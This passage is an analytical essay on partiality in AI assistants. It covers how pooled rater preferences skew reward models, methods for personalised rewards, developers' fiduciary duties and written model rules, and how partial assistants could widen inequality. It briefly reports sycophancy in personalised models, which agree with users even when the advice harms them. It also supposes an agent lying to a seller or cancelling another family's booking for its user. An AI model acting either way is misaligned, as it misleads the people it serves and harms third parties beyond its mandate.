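Suppose 70% of the raters live in country A and 30% in country B. They compare drafts that would help a sick person in A with drafts that would help an equally sick person in B. In both countries, raters choose their compatriot 75% of the time. The share of all choices that go to the person in A is

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the person in A. A policy trained to raise the score will recommend that person to everyone, including users in B. The raters in both countries applied the same principle, that people may favour their compatriots, but the reward model has learned that people in A matter more, even if no rater believes this.

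If the developers had recruited equal numbers of raters from both countries, the gap would be zero. Neutrality may be right for some systems, but here it would result only from how the raters were recruited, and users in both countries would lose the loyalty that the raters showed.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's country in this example. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard training ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the alternatives.

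This rule can give too little weight to people who have a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most of the customers are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the information lowers the wellbeing of each of 80 well-off students by 1 unit and raises that of each of 20 poor students by 20 units. Mentioning the grant does 400 units of good and 80 of harm, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always work out the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

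Pooling can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the raters in B chose their compatriot every time, the share for the person in A would fall from 60% to 52.5%. If the raters in A then did the same, the share would rise to 70%.

### Telling the reward model who is asking

The simplest remedy is to state the relationship in the text that raters judge. When a father writes "my daughter", the reward model receives those words, and a rater who knows neither the father nor the daughter can judge whether a draft is good advice for a father. The rater's own children should then influence the rating much less, and the model can learn a general rule about parents.

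For the two countries, developers could add a term to the score that applies only when the person in need is the user's compatriot. This term must equal ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, to fit the raters' choices. A separate term for living in A would be zero.

| Who is asking | Gap in favour of the person in A, pooled model | Gap with a compatriot term |
|---|---|---|
| A user in A | +0.41 | +1.10 |
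| A user in B | +0.41 | −1.10 |
| An international charity with no home country | +0.41 | 0 |

The charity benefits from this change as much as the individual users do. The pooled model would have given it advice that favoured A only because of where the raters lived.

Developers can separate the terms "lives in A" and "is the rater's compatriot" only if they recruit raters in both countries. If every rater lived in A, both terms would pick out the same people. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies this problem in general and argues that a system must observe users varied enough to reveal the dimensions that matter for individual recommendations.

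A more ambitious approach is to learn a separate reward for each user. Several recent methods listed in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* assume that people's preferences differ along only a few dimensions, which should let a system estimate a new user's reward from a few of her choices. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes several ways to apply that reward. Developers could train a separate policy for every user or, more efficiently, add a small user-specific component to a shared one. They could also use the reward to steer the shared policy as it writes. The easiest method is to have the shared policy write several drafts and pick the one that the user's reward model scores highest. This needs no further training of the policy, but it can't help the father unless at least one draft puts his daughter first.

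Sometimes developers don't know what divides their raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that something the developers haven't identified is affecting the raters' choices. The researchers tested this on comparisons from two groups of raters, one judging which answer was more helpful and the other which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained on each group separately, but only 53% when they combined the groups.

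They then scored each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that divide raters. On prompts written to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the better of the two cautious versions. That version was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

In the two-country case, a cautious system might prefer a draft that divides the money between the patients. That could be a good compromise for a charity, but it wouldn't give users in either country the loyalty they want. The method also needs varied comparisons, because a 60% majority on this pair alone could mean either that the countries disagree or that every rater leans slightly towards A.

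### The costs of personal rewards

Reward models are still not very good at judging what a particular person wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the person asking wanted from an answer. For every question, a language model wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that did not. The best reward model preferred the answer that met the criteria 76% of the time in its best category, where guessing would give 50%. Models the researchers had fine-tuned for personal preferences scored between 49% and 68%.

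Even the 76% may overstate the winning model's ability. That model, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the answers and was given no information about the users. People who checked the answers rated those that ignored the user's criteria somewhat less helpful in general, so a model could often choose correctly without knowing anything about the user.

Adding users' past questions to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned this history into a list of likely criteria. With the true criteria, accuracy was almost perfect. This suggests that an assistant should ask the father whose interests he wants to put first, because guessing from his old conversations is much less reliable. But Ma and colleagues did not test moral questions, and a father may find it harder to say how much weight his daughter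 should get than what he wants from a film review.

Personalisation can also make a system too agreeable. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) reports that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was one of the main failures of personalised systems in recent tests of ten leading models. Some models agreed with users even when the users' circumstances made the recommendation harmful. A father who has half decided to spend his retirement savings on his daughter's wedding needs an adviser that will tell him if he can't afford it.

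A reward learned from one person's choices will include any hostility those choices express, so a general rule about relationships is safer. Developers can test such a rule by swapping the countries in a prompt. If a user in country A gets help favouring a compatriot over someone in country B, a user in B should get the same help favouring a compatriot over someone in A. This test would catch hostility towards one nationality while still allowing loyalty that everyone may show to their compatriots.

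Developers would still have to decide which relationships should have their own term in the model, because a term for members of the same race might improve the fit to the data as much as a term for parents.

### Whose relationships count

When the father asks an assistant for advice, it should give weight to his relationships, not to the raters' families or the developer's business partners. It can tell him what the clinic would do with the money without treating his daughter as one child among millions. If another parent asks about the same scarce medicine, she should get equally loyal help. The two assistants would then be working for opposite outcomes, so someone impartial has to decide who gets the medicine.

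An agent that spends the user's money has more power, because the money may be gone before anyone reads its reasoning. It seems reasonable for a mother's agent to buy what her son needs before it looks for a good charity, since she could do the same herself. But her permission covers only what is hers to give, so the agent shouldn't lie to a seller or cancel another family's booking for her son's sake. It should also ask her before acting on a loyalty it has only inferred, since a donor may not want her money to stay where she lives.

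People may hold such agents to a stricter standard than they hold each other. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 British adults how socially appropriate it was to divide £10 with a stranger in various ways. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer. Half judged a person dividing the money herself, and the rest judged a language model dividing it on someone's behalf.

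Participants rated an equal split highest in both cases. But on a scale from −1 to 1, their rating for giving away only £4 was 0.21 lower when the model did it. The difference was smaller, and mostly not significant, for divisions that favoured the stranger.

Participants therefore seem to dislike a machine taking advantage of others for its user. However, they also rated an equal split 0.20 lower when the model made it, so they may partly disapprove of leaving the decision to a machine at all. In a second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, Niszczota and Antoniou found no significant difference between a model and a person who turned down an offer on their own or someone else's behalf. Neither experiment involved a relative, and people may judge a model that keeps money for its user more harshly than one that spends it on the user's child.

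A system that allocates public funds should ignore the relationships of its operators and of the people who rated its training drafts. Any priority for a country's own citizens should come from its laws, not from raters' preference for their compatriots. Even a leftover gap of 0.41 would be serious here, because it would influence every decision. The system would also have to check claims about relationships that an ordinary assistant can take on trust, because people have more reason to lie to a system that hands out money.

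### Whether the system can owe anybody loyalty

We could ask whether the assistant has duties of its own to the father. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) reviews the disagreement about what a moral agent is. On the weakest view, a moral agent only needs to be able to behave as morality requires. Stronger views require responsibility, which philosophers commonly think depends on control over one's actions and awareness of their moral implications. An assistant could be a moral agent on the weakest view simply because it gives honest, loyal advice.

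Even if the assistant were a moral agent, it would have a special obligation to the father only if it had the right kind of tie to him, such as a promise or a valuable relationship. It is doubtful that a system has committed itself to anything when its developer decided how it would behave and can change that behaviour next week.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) assigns fiduciary duties to the developer. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has discretion over interests that are central to another person's welfare and that the person can't adequately protect alone. Developers control what an assistant remembers and how it responds, and users come to rely on it over months. Lange argues that a developer who designs an assistant to appear to act for its user has in effect undertaken to act in the user's interest, even if the terms of service deny it.

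He derives four duties from this. Loyalty forbids the developer from putting its own interests ahead of the user's. Care requires it to find out how the assistant may be harming people. Good faith limits the purposes for which it may change the system, and candour requires it to tell users what they need to know. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from is disloyal even if the investment does well. Similarly, a developer would be disloyal if it let its interest in keeping the father online shape the advice he gets about his daughter.

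On this account, the assistant can be partial to the father's daughter without owing her anything. It considers her interests in its advice because he cares about them. Developers would also need to be candid about the corrections they make. If an update made the assistant count every child equally, they should tell the father before he next asks about university fees.

Lange's account covers assistants that people use over long periods, so it may not apply to a foundation that consults a model once. He leaves open what a developer should do when two users' interests conflict, as in the case of the two parents with one dose. He also notes that to detect harm, a developer must build the capacity to watch users more closely, which gives it more power over them. An assistant that keeps a record of the people its user loves raises the same worry.

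A different proposal makes the system itself partial to the people it knows. Cochinescu (2026), in *Love for Believable AI*, guarantees every user a basic level of service and divides a fixed surplus, such as longer answers and unprompted messages, according to each user's history. A user's weight is

g = τ(1 − e^(−d/12))

Here d is the number of conversational turns the user has taken, and τ is a "trust" score between 0 and 1 that rises as she engages with the system. In Cochinescu's example, an established user with d = 40 and τ = 0.8 has a weight of 0.77, while a newcomer with d = 4 and τ = 0.1 has a weight of 0.03. If the system divides eight unprompted messages among these two and a third user whose weight is 0.25, the established user gets six, the third user two and the newcomer none.

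Cochinescu, who works on a commercial companion app, would require developers to disclose this favouritism and forbid them from basing it on payment or using it to keep people attached. He tested the mechanism only on simulated users. In the largest test, about nine tenths of the measured favouritism remained when he replaced a user's history with someone else's, so most of it did not depend on who the user was.

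This mechanism makes the assistant partial to the father, when he wants help being partial to his daughter. Developers could still use its limits by capping the extra weight that the assistant gives to a user's family, telling users what the cap is, and setting a minimum standard for how it treats everyone else. Scheffler's M is a cap of this kind. The extra weight that the mechanism gives some users is harder to defend, because it goes to those who have already spent the most time with the system, while a newcomer may need help more.

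### What developers' written rules allow

OpenAI's public rules for its models give users considerable room to be partial. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI wrote that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want models to pursue this goal autonomously. Models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in an order of priority that OpenAI sets. OpenAI reasoned that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. A model that rejected the father's request because the clinic could do more good would not fit this approach.

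OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users direct the model's work within limits set by OpenAI and developers. Models may use conversations and memories to work out what users want. Care, one of the five values, also covers other people, because it means attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

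This seems to support different behaviour in different roles. Social norms let a father favour his daughter, while professional norms forbid an official from favouring her own. But we can't tell from the values how much harm to outsiders a user's loyalty can justify. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The choice between the fees and the clinic would be a more useful example.

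Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as its final authority on how its Claude models should behave. It wrote the document for its general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit it. A company could similarly give a public allocator stricter rules than a personal assistant. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, so a foundation or ministry would still need to test the model it uses.

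### Whether partial assistants multiply advantages

C, who had no friends, lost out when A and B became friends, and assistants could make such losses much larger. If every assistant works for its user's family and friends, people with rich or well-connected relatives may gain the most.

Even a symmetrical rule can have this effect. Suppose countries A and B have equally many users, but each user in A gives $100 to charity and each user in B gives $10. Everyone gives 75% to compatriots. For every two users, one from each country, people in A receive $77.50 and people in B receive $32.50. An even division would give each country $55. The rule treats users equally but not the people who need help. If the assistants only carry out gifts that people would have made anyway, they haven't caused this inequality. They would make it worse if they encouraged users to give a larger share to compatriots.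 If they doubled everyone's giving and left the shares unchanged, the gap would double too, but people in B would receive $65 instead of $32.50.

It also matters whether one person's gain is another's loss. When an assistant helps a father understand his daughter's asthma, no other child becomes worse off, but if it helps a child win the last place at a selective school, another child loses that place. Suppose a richer child has a 60% chance of beating a poorer one to the place, and the chance depends on the difference between their scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The richer child's score is then 0.41 higher. An assistant adds 1 to the score of any child whose family has one, except in the third row of the table, where it doubles the existing lead.

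| Who has an assistant | Richer child's chance of the place |
|---|---|
| Neither family | 60% |
| Both, and it helps them equally | 60% |
| Both, and it doubles the existing lead | 69% |
| Only the richer family | 80% |
| Only the poorer family | 36% |

The objection is therefore strongest when only some families have a good assistant, or when assistants most help people who already have money and contacts. Competition might widen access. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) proves that, under certain market conditions, every user gets the benefits of a fully aligned model when companies can offer different users different models, even if no company shares any user's aims. This is encouraging, but only for people who have an assistant. Giving each user what she wants also won't protect a child whose parents want little for her.

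Making every assistant impartial would probably not solve the problem, because rich families would still hire tutors and admissions consultants, and poorer families would lose an adviser that took their side. The school can do more by ignoring polished essays or drawing lots among qualified children. For donations, it would help if assistants did not assume users want to favour their compatriots. That preference is harder to justify than a parent's preference for their own child, and a user who holds it can easily say so.
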